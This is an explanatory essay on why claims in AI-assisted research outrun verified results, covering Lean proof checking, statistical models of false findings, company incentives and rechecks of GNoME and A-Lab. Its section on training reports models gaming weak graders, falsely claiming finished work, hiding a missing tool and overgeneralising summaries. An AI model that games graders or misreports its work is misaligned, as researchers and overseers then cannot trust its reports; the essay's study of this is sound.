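# How AI-assisted research projects report their progress, and why their claims run ahead of verified results

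## Claimed, checked and verified results

In AI-assisted research, an AI system does part of the work that scientists and mathematicians used to do themselves, such as writing code, running experiments, drafting a paper or proposing a proof. Whoever ran the system is usually the first to report how well the work went, and sometimes the system writes that report. Checks by anyone else come later and often cover only part of the claim.

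A claimed result is a finding that a project says it has obtained, whether or not anyone has checked it. It becomes a verified result when someone or something independent of its producer has checked it by a stated method. The claim gap is the difference between a project's claimed results and its verified results at a given date.

The share of results that count as verified depends on the date and the method of checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released machine-written papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed their status four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody had yet confirmed that the theorems in the Lean files matched those in the papers. OpenAI had already withdrawn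 three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. The share verified by formal proof on 10 October was therefore 42% if a computer-checked proof is enough, and zero if someone must also have confirmed that the theorems match. Neither figure is an estimate of how many of the results are true.

### Who reports

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out research steps itself. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, includes any system that chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research. The agent typically writes a summary at the end of a run, but nothing ensures that the summary matches what happened. Checking it requires the execution trace, the full log of what the agent did, including failed runs and discarded results. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) adds that the log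 is good evidence only if the agent had no way to rewrite it.

Mathematicians who put their names on a paper make a fairly definite promise that they understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) spells out this promise. It was written by AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI worries that a person can now prompt a model for a proof and be unable to do any of these things. An AI-assisted paper may therefore look like any other paper while its authors know much less about it than authors used to.

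The remaining reporters are laboratories, the companies that build the models. They announce discoveries ("our model has proved this conjecture") and measures of their own progress, such as the share of their research that their models now carry out. Outsiders often have no access to the model behind a discovery or the internal records behind a measure. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, noted that the most impressive mathematical results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about the experiments.

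### Where they report, and what an outsider can see there

| Channel | What an outsider can inspect | What usually stays out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social media post | The wording of the claim and its date | Nearly everything else |
| Company post | The claim, some chosen figures, links | The runs behind the figures, sometimes the result itself |
| Preprint (a paper its authors post before peer review) | The argument or method and the reported numbers | Runs that the authors left out; whether the numbers agree with the logs |
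| Code repository | The code and, if the producer uploads them, logs, Lean files and a history of revisions | Whatever the producer did not upload, often including the model |
| System card (a laboratory's document on the tests it ran on a new model) | Descriptions of tests, and scores | Most raw transcripts, private test questions, internal versions of the model |

The channel limits what others can check, and producers often release much less than it allows. A repository can hold everything needed to repeat an experiment, yet of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code and only 38% released random seeds or execution traces. OpenAI's October release consisted of a company post and a repository. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the repository held Lean versions of many proofs, estimates of computing cost, statistics on how many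 problems the model had attempted and ten summaries of its reasoning. Leech and colleagues objected to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because a compressed summary is not a log.

One announcement can also mix different levels of access. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. The company released the model's output for two of them, on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so outsiders could start work on those claims that day. It held back the third, a 1,147-page proof that the Yang–Mills theory of physics rests on sound mathematics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

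### Grades of checking

The weakest check is a model's evaluation of its own work. Ding and colleagues cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it graded itself.

Another model's opinion is somewhat better, because that model didn't produce the transcript, but it is still an opinion. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, about the October papers. The model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". That answer is a reason to check the proof more closely, but it doesn't refute the proof.

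How much a model reviewer can catch depends heavily on what it gets to see. Waks and Glocker built eight pairs of small study packages, one clean and one with a planted fault, and showed each package to 18 models from three companies. The models flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases, abstained on 32 and failed to return an answer on eight. They never passed a faulty package as clean, so the false-accept rate (the share of wrong results that a check lets through) was zero in this test. At least 16 of the 18 models noticed when a package contradicted itself, for instance with unequal computing budgets for the two methods under comparison, but only one noticed when something was missing, such as a required results file. Eight home-made pairs in a preprint are a small basis, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge, but the reason a missing file is hard to catch doesn't depend on the numbers. Two packages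 can be identical while the study plan required the file in one case and not in the other, and a reviewer that sees only the packages can't tell those cases apart.

Code that runs is the next kind of evidence. It shows that the program exists and finishes, which is more than a confident written description shows, but it shows little about whether the finding is correct. Waks and Glocker give the example of a correctly programmed accuracy score that passes every software test but is invalid because it was computed on the wrong portion of the data.

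Reproduction means someone else runs the released code on the same data, with the same seeds, and gets the same numbers. A seed is a number that sets a program's random choices, so a rerun with the same seed makes the same ones. Reproduction rules out invented figures and many copying errors, but it repeats any mistake in the study's design. Replication is the stronger check, in which another team redoes the study with its own code or its own data and looks for the same finding. Some fields swap the two terms.

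Expert reviewers can judge whether a result is new, whether a comparison is fair, and whether an argument establishes what its authors say it does, none of which a rerun can show. But expert review is slow and sometimes inconclusive. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with very large computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

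The highest grade is a formal proof with a statement match, meaning that a computer has checked every step and someone has confirmed that the formalized theorem is the one in the paper. Only mathematics and some software can reach this grade. A formal proof doesn't show whether the theorem is new or worth having, which is one reason to keep experts involved. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommended that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

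This order is debatable. Ding and colleagues have an eight-step ladder that also puts formal proof at the top and the model's own judgment at the bottom, but they place executable tests well above human experts. They rank checks by how hard it is for the system being tested to pass without being right, and an expert can be misled where a test cannot. Distinguishing code that runs from a test of the claim itself resolves part of the disagreement. A test that checks the answers and counts the steps is better evidence than any reader's judgment that a program multiplies matrices in fewer steps, but nothing in the repository tests a claim that a method will help hospitals. Ding and colleagues also note that their ladder grades checks, not systems, so one paper can contain claims at several levels.

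### Lean and the statement match

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type (a specification) and a proof as a program that meets the specification, so checking a proof means checking that the program has the right type. A small program called the kernel does the final check. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's internals, explains that the kernel is kept small so that users need not trust the much larger body of tools around it. Formalisation means translating a theorem and its proof into such a language, and the result can be much longer than the original. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI model's 18-page proof on a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly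 because the paper could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and describes increasingly strict checks of the proof. The ordinary tick in the editor shows that Lean's kernel has accepted the proof, but it can appear even when an earlier lemma contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Listing the axioms behind the theorem reveals this gap. The next check uses a separate tool to replay the stored proof through the kernel. For proofs that might actively mislead, which the manual says include unreviewed AI-generated proofs, a tool called Comparator builds the submission in isolation and confirms that it proves a statement that the person checking it wrote beforehand. The manual lists human error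 in that statement among the remaining risks.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, show how small the error can be. Their example is the theorem that every continuous function *f* on a compact set *K* attains its maximum. A faithful formal version requires *K* to be non-empty and then states:

∃ *x* ∈ *K* such that ∀ *y* ∈ *K*, *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

In words, some single point *x* has a value at least as large as every other. Leave out "non-empty" and the statement is false, because an empty set has no points at all. (The English sentence leaves it out too; mathematicians supply it without thinking.) Swap the two quantifiers and the statement becomes:

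∀ *y* ∈ *K*, ∃ *x* ∈ *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

This is trivially true, since one can always take *x* = *y*, and it has nothing to do with maxima. Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed, and it will accept a correct proof of the trivial one just as it accepts a proof of the real theorem. In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found this kind of drift in 19% of the formalisations that a leading automatic system produced from graduate-level analysis. The rate may not carry over to other systems, since it comes from one workshop paper that tested one system.

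Even when a Lean proof and a paper state the same theorem, checking the Lean proof does not verify the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two proofs use different arguments. One step in the written proof is meant to bound a pressure term multiplied by the fourth power of a certain function, while the Lean proof factors out only the square and does not use a published result that the paper relies on. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. If he is right, the theorem has a checked proof, but the proof in the paper remains unchecked.

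### Four forms of the claim gap

Sometimes the result is false. Suppose an agent reports that a training method raises accuracy on a set of medical scans from 81% to 88%. Another team reruns the code, finds that some of the test scans were also in the training data, and sees no gain once those scans are removed.

A result can also be true but not be what its producer claimed. For example, a company might announce that its model has proved a conjecture about all finite networks, and the proof might be correct. But a 1987 article may already contain the result, the proof may cover only networks without triangles, or the Lean file may prove a theorem about a related but different property. Much overclaiming consists of stating a result more strongly, more broadly or with more certainty than the evidence supports. Rechecking the proof line by line will not reveal this problem, because the proof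 is correct.

A true result can also mislead if its producer leaves out the failures. If a laboratory reports that its model solved six open problems, and experts confirm all six, readers could still be misled if the laboratory doesn't mention that the model tried 900. The missing number is the denominator, the number of problems or runs attempted. Epoch AI reported its denominators when it gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, one attempt at each of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. The model solved two. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups brought the total to five. "Two of 68" and "five of 68" are both correct, but the first run cost roughly $20,000 in computing, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

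Omitting failed runs can invalidate a finding from a noisy experiment, though omitting failed attempts doesn't make a proof less valid. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in any one run, the chance of at least one apparent improvement in 40 independent runs is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Waks and Glocker propose that researchers fix the list of expected runs before they start. If they planned 24 runs and 20 finished, the record must account for all 24, because the 20 may look perfectly consistent on their own.

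Finally, a result may be true even though nobody has checked it. Suppose a company announces that its model has designed a catalyst that halves the energy needed to make ammonia, but withholds the formula until it has filed a patent. Outsiders have no grounds for calling the catalyst either a discovery or a mistake. A claim is unverified when other people have not yet confirmed it, which does not make it false. Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but the referees were never able to certify all of it. In 2014 he and his collaborators completed a formal proof using proof assistants, confirming that the conjecture was true.

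## Why claims run ahead of checks

Part of the gap between claims and checks is only delay, because nobody can check a result before someone has produced it. Incentives widen the gap, because researchers and companies often gain from an announcement as soon as they make it, whether or not the result later holds up. Training can also push research agents towards claiming results before they are checked. Outsiders can often document an incentive, such as a hiring committee that counts papers, but they usually have to guess at a particular person's motives.

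### False findings without fraud

Medical researchers ran into this problem long before research agents existed. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a field as a pool of hypotheses, some true and some false, and a study as a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer. In his model, *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a relationship that exists. Its false-positive rate, α, is its chance of reporting a relationship that doesn't exist, which researchers conventionally set at 5%. The share of positive findings that are true is then:

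(power × *R*) / (power × *R* + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of which are true, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. They will detect 80 of the true hypotheses and get false positives for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of the 125 positive findings, or 36%, will be false, even though everyone followed the rules.

Ioannidis then added bias, meaning anything in a study's design, analysis or reporting that turns what should have been a negative result into a reported finding. If bias does this to a fifth of the negative results in the example, the researchers report 84 true findings and 216 false ones, and the share that are true drops to 28%. Competition has a similar effect if readers hear only about the successes, as does leaving out failed runs. If ten teams independently test every hypothesis in the example, without bias, about 40% of the false ones will produce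 at least one positive finding, and only about 22% of the hypotheses with a positive finding will be true.

Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true where financial interests are larger, because those interests can increase bias, and where more teams are pursuing the same results. When many teams compete, they rush to publish their most impressive positive results, and a negative result may become worth publishing only once it refutes a rival's claim. He gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field whose methods were still experimental and whose researchers reported only their "best" results.

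Claims from very large searches are the least likely to be true. In Ioannidis's example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten really have one. If the study has 60% power, a variant that barely passes the usual significance threshold has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being one of the ten. That is 12 times the chance for a variant picked at random, but the claimed link is still almost certainly false.

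Some statisticians think the title is too strong. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular because the model limits even good studies to modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the findings in his examples had between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true, depending on the type of study. So the formula is useful for identifying what makes a finding less trustworthy, but much less useful for estimating how much of any actual literature is false.

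### How poor methods spread

Researchers can know about a problem for decades without fixing it. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) looked at 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved, despite repeated and widely cited appeals for larger studies.

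One explanation is that competition selects for research methods much as nature selects for traits. Laboratories differ in how careful they are. Less careful methods take less time and produce more positive results, which journals prefer, so researchers who use them publish more. Committees hire and promote people with many publications, and those people train students who take the same methods to their own laboratories. Standards can fall this way without anyone cheating or even noticing.

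Smaldino and McElreath tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each one has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, and a power, *W*. Its false-positive rate is:

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

The laboratories start with statistical power *W* = 0.8 and effort *e* = 75, which gives the conventional false-positive rate of 5%. At a given power, more effort lowers that rate but also means fewer studies. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals accept every new positive result and no new negative ones.

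According to the model's formulas, a laboratory publishes more when it puts less effort into each study. At the starting level of effort, it begins a study in about 62% of time steps, and 12.5% of those studies come out positive. At the lowest level, it begins a study in every time step, and 68% come out positive. The low-effort laboratory therefore publishes almost nine times as many papers, but about 88% of its findings are false, compared with 36% at the starting level. At each step, the simulation removes an old laboratory and copies a successful one with small random changes, so effort falls over the generations when statistical power stays fixed.

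Replication did not stop this in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, even though they made conditions very favourable to it. Journals accepted every replication, each replication earned half as much credit as a new result, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit that the finding had earned. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly when they forced half of all studies to be replications. Unless others replicate every study several times, some careless laboratories escape detection, and the simulation copies those laboratories.

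In 2023, Smaldino and McElreath published a correction for a coding error that had prevented the laboratories in their model from acting on their own evolving replication rates. The published results on how replication rates evolve therefore didn't match the model described in the text. They say the conclusions survive, and the error should not affect the runs with a fixed replication rate, but the correction took seven years to appear.

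The simulation shows that selection alone can degrade methods. It can't show how much of the problem in real science comes from selection, because real committees care about more than the number of papers. AI-assisted research could speed up this selection. A student needs years to learn a laboratory's habits and set up elsewhere, but if a research agent gets papers accepted, anyone can copy it in an afternoon.

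### The arithmetic of cheap attempts

AI systems make attempts cheap, and checking has not become cheap at the same rate. The effect on announced results follows from a calculation very like Ioannidis's. Let *c* be the share of attempts that are correct. Let *s* be the rate at which a check accepts correct results, and *f* its false-accept rate. If a project announces everything that passes, the wrong share of its announced results is:

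(1 − *c*)*f* / (*cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10% are correct, and a check accepts 90% of the correct results and 10% of the wrong ones. The check passes 90 of the 100 correct results and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so half of the announced results are wrong. If it accepted only 1% of the wrong results, nine would pass, and about 9% of the announced results would be wrong.

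The table below, also with invented numbers, keeps *s* at 90% and varies the rest.

| Attempts | Share correct (*c*) | False-accept rate (*f*) | Correct results announced | Wrong results announced | Wrong share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 92% |
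| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |

Making ten times as many attempts with the same check produces ten times as many false claims, even if the share of claims that are wrong stays at 50%. That share may also rise, because when each attempt costs very little, a project can try problems that the model has almost no chance of solving, which lowers *c*. In the fourth row, none of the 9,000 additional attempts produces a correct result, and 92% of the project's announced results are wrong. At that success rate, the check would need a false-accept rate of roughly 1 in 2,000 to keep the wrong share at 5%.

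Repeated attempts at one problem also make false claims more likely. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing the check. If the project lets the model try 20 times and announces the first answer that passes, it has an 88% chance of announcing a false solution. This assumes that the check errs independently on each answer. If the model keeps making the same mistake and the check always rejects it, more attempts don't raise the risk.

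The claim gap also grows when projects announce results faster than experts can check them, even if every result is true. The first row of the table has 180 announced results. If experts can examine 100 in a month, 80 remain unverified at the end of it. The third row has 1,800, so the same experts would leave 1,700 unverified.

Lean greatly lowers *f* for the proof itself. But people usually have to check whether the formal statement matches the intended one and whether the result is new, and these checks have their own error rate.

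### What a company gains by announcing early

An AI company has a further reason to announce before the checks are complete, which is that a rival may get there first. A rough calculation shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose a laboratory has an unchecked result that it considers 90% likely to be right, and a thorough check would take a month. A headline today is worth *V*. If the result turns out to be wrong, which has probability *p* = 0.1, the public correction costs *K*. If the laboratory waits, it gets its headline only if the result survives the check and no rival announces the same thing in the meantime. Say a rival does so with probability *q* = 0.2. On average, announcing today is better whenever:

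*V* − *pK* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*V*

With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the harm from a correction is more than 2.8 times the benefit of the headline. Without a rival, the harm would only have to exceed the benefit. If outsiders catch only one in four wrong results, the threshold rises from 2.8 to 11.2. The example is invented and leaves out conscience, but it shows why a modest penalty for being wrong may change very little.

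Smaldino and McElreath cite research in which retractions substantially reduced citations to the earlier work of the academics involved. They also note that scholars who haven't heard of a refutation often go on citing the refuted finding. A company's headline reaches more people than an academic paper, and many of them will never see the correction.

Headlines about discoveries help AI companies raise money and recruit researchers. Investors in these companies are largely betting on what future models will do, and a famous theorem is easier to grasp than a benchmark score. Ambitious researchers also want to work where discoveries happen. These incentives don't show that anyone at a particular laboratory timed or worded an announcement to please investors. Internal messages or testimony could show that. Without such evidence, it is just as possible that the team was excited, believed the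 result and wanted outside experts to start work on it.

Mathematicians have complained publicly about these incentives. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) tells policymakers that the technology industry has a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

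The working group specifically objects that companies announce mathematical results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and so get publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate the work. The group thinks this exaggerates the AI system's role and undervalues the earlier human work it drew on. It also objects when companies treat success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning ability.

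Alper and colleagues want mathematicians to disclose the tools and computing resources they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and supply formal proofs where feasible. They ask professional bodies to keep insisting on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases in a supporting role, and to back research laboratories that are financially independent of industry. They want policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, before relying on a press release. They also want companies that work with mathematicians to meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and to let employees and contributors speak openly about corporate policies. The declaration isn't binding on any of these groups, and the working group acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

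The declaration is limited evidence. It asserts the commercial incentive but doesn't count how many announcements overstated their results. Its signatories also have an interest in the matter, since they stand to lose credit, influence and perhaps jobs. But anyone can check the complaint about channels against the record. OpenAI, for example, announced a Yang–Mills proof that it had not released.

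### What training rewards

A research agent's incentives come from its training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores each one with a grader (a test, a person or another model), and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more common. If the grader sees only the final report, an account of an experiment that never ran scores the same as an equally convincing account of one that did. Inventing the account takes less work, so training can favour it even if nobody intends that.

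OpenAI produced this effect on purpose in an experiment described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), by training a model against a weak grader that it could fool. The model's accuracy rose according to the weak grader but fell according to a stronger one. A developer who looked only at the weak grader's scores would have reported progress.

Graders can also give higher scores for simple features that are easy to exploit, such as length. HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, compares each answer with a list of points that a good answer should make, so a longer answer has more chances to include them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for length. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, averaged 3,818 characters per answer, and the adjustment lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

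Developers now test directly for false reports of finished work. OpenAI measured how often a model's final message on coding tasks misrepresented what it had done, for instance by reporting an action or check it never performed. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In another test, where a search tool the model needed was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and removed its usual instructions against deception, so the rates will differ in ordinary use. A fourfold improvement could also mean a drop from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%, which are very different levels of honesty.

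Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports an automated audit of about 3,200 investigations per model. One of the audit's measures, "false completion claims", covers cases where a model describes a task as complete, successful or verified when it isn't. Anthropic found that Opus 5 misled users about as often as Anthropic's recent models or less often, and that it was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, though some of its confessions were over-dramatic. The audit also looked for reasoning about how to please the grader, which sometimes appeared in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, and was significantly rarer in Opus 5.

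In a test closer to scientific work, Anthropic gave its models a dataset and analysis code, with a flaw planted in one or the other. Opus 5 and two of its predecessors identified the flaw every time. This is good news for research agents, but Anthropic describes the planted errors as obvious, and the errors that mislead real researchers are usually harder to spot.

The same card also reports results from a factual knowledge test that allows a model to decline to answer. Opus 5 was right 11% more often than the previous Opus model, but it also gave false answers 6% more often, because it declined less. OpenAI's post on confessions describes how some training datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. That could make a model decline less often, but whether it explains Anthropic's result is unknown.

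The confessions in that post are meant to separate the two rewards. After giving its answer, the model writes a second report on whether it followed its instructions, and a different grader scores that report only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't lower the original answer's score. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence "(12)", though it has 11 words, and then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

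OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unconfessed would be higher. In the experiment with the weak grader, the confessions became more accurate even as the answers got worse. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. In research, confessions therefore can't reveal a mistake the agent hasn't noticed, such as test data in its training set.

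Reviewers can push in the same direction as graders. Smaldino and McElreath mention that, until shortly before they wrote, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* refused to publish failed replications of studies it had published. If developers judge research agents by how many of their papers get accepted, and the reviewers also prefer positive results, developers will select agents that find positive results. This preference is well documented among human journals, but I am inferring that it would affect research agents, and the effect depends on how developers choose between agents.

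### Summaries that broaden the findings

A claim can also become broader when someone summarises the finished research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. A summary can turn a finding about particular participants into a statement about a whole category of people, change a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation.

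One trial found that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a statement that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion of one of these broader kinds. ChatGPT-4o produced one in 65 of its 100 summaries, and in 80 when Peters and Chin-Yee told it to avoid inaccuracies. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24, and overall the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries with those by the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises medical research for doctors. The odds of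 a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries.

Some of these shifts are slight. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening a claim, though many careful writers would do it without thinking. *NEJM Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to drop qualifications. They also raise the possibility that models picked up the habit from human scientists, who overgeneralise too.

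The newest models in the study, including ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were current in March 2025. Most of the newer models did worse than the older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did not, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting how the models of late 2026 behave. The 2026 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic of false completion claims and planted flaws don't settle the question either, because a model can report its own work honestly and still leave out the 26 weeks when reporting someone else's.

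### Pressures in the other direction

Competition also gives people reasons to find mistakes. Ioannidis pointed out that refuting a rival's claim in a prestigious journal is attractive, and that a hot field sometimes develops larger studies and better standards because so much is at stake. A laboratory that announces a proof of a famous theorem can expect its competitors and many mathematicians to look for errors, but fewer people check less famous claims.

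Independent checks can be very effective when they happen. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accepted Ioannidis's argument but showed that replication raises the chance that a finding is true. In the invented example, half of the announced results were wrong. If each result must pass two independent checks of the same quality, 81 correct results and nine wrong ones get through, so the wrong share falls to 10%. The checks must be independent because two graders built on the same model may well accept the same mistakes.

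Moonesinghe and colleagues also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Reputation also matters, especially for named mathematicians and scientists, who need colleagues to trust their next paper. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation suggests that punishing failed replications isn't enough while careers depend on output. But institutions can change what they reward. A later simulation study found that *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*.

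Finally, laboratories need true results for their own work. A company that uses coding agents to build its next model loses time and money whenever an agent falsely reports that a test passed, so it has a practical reason to measure and reduce such reports. In mathematics, the Leiden working group explains, developers value formal proofs because a computer can check them automatically and so provide almost unlimited feedback for training. A checker that accepted wrong proofs would train the model to produce more of them. But a company can meet its own need for true results by keeping an accurate private list of the doubtful ones, while its public post gives only the headline claim.

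## Early AI discovery claims and their rechecks, 2023 to mid-2025

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on AI and new materials. One listed millions of crystals that a model predicted would be stable. The other reported that a robotic laboratory had made dozens of new compounds in under three weeks. Chemists disputed both papers, and the arguments continued into 2026.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

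Google DeepMind's system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) proposes crystals and predicts their energies. Its developers reported 2.2 million new structures below the "convex hull", the lowest energy that known compounds, alone or mixed, can reach at a given composition. A structure below the hull should be stable because breaking up into known compounds wouldn't lower its energy. Many of the new structures could still lower their energy by breaking up into other new ones, so the developers considered only about 380,000 stable.

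The evidence was mostly computational, with energies calculated using density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons behave in a solid. Google DeepMind (2023) also announced that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. These show that some predictions match real crystals, but they are about 0.2% of the 380,000 structures and provide little evidence about the rest.

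For *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME's public explorer, then picked ten at random from the full list of 384,870. Their main objection was that GNoME gives every element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random (compositional disorder). The calculations assume absolute zero, where even a tiny energy advantage is enough to keep the elements apart. At the temperatures where chemists make these compounds, entropy usually mixes them. One entry puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, though the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. If they mix, the "new" crystal has the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

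Artificial ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could look for it across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, covering about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that can't be used in ordinary materials.

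Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful, though they thought the method promising. All ten of their random entries had a known structural relative. That alone is a weak objection, since chemists, including these two, count a new composition in a known structure as a new compound. The disorder is a more serious objection, because it means the predicted crystal may never form.

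Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims. Later tests have mostly supported the critics on disorder. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) used a machine-learning model to estimate that 80–84% of GNoME's entries would be disordered. GNoME has many compounds of four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder, but even among three-element compounds the estimate was 59–65%, compared with 35–39% for Alexandria, a competing database.

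*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) tested the energies directly by swapping similar atoms between sites. The arrangements were interchangeable below 300 K, roughly room temperature, in 18 of 23 GNoME entries and in none of ten experimental structures. The 23 entries had already failed a plausibility test, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole database. By December 2025, critics had also called for the original paper to be retracted, saying that many of its crystals were duplicates, *Chemical & Engineering News* reported.

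### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, was supposed to close the gap between predicting new materials and making them. Algorithms selected recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other algorithms assessed whether the intended compound had formed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023) reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

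The evidence was X-ray diffraction. A crystal contains regularly spaced planes of atoms, and X-rays reflecting off neighbouring planes reinforce each other only at certain angles. Bragg's law gives these angles:

*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

Here *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the distance between planes, *θ* the angle between the beam and the planes, and *n* a whole number. A detector moving around a powdered sample therefore records a series of peaks. Their positions reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms the unit contains and where they are.

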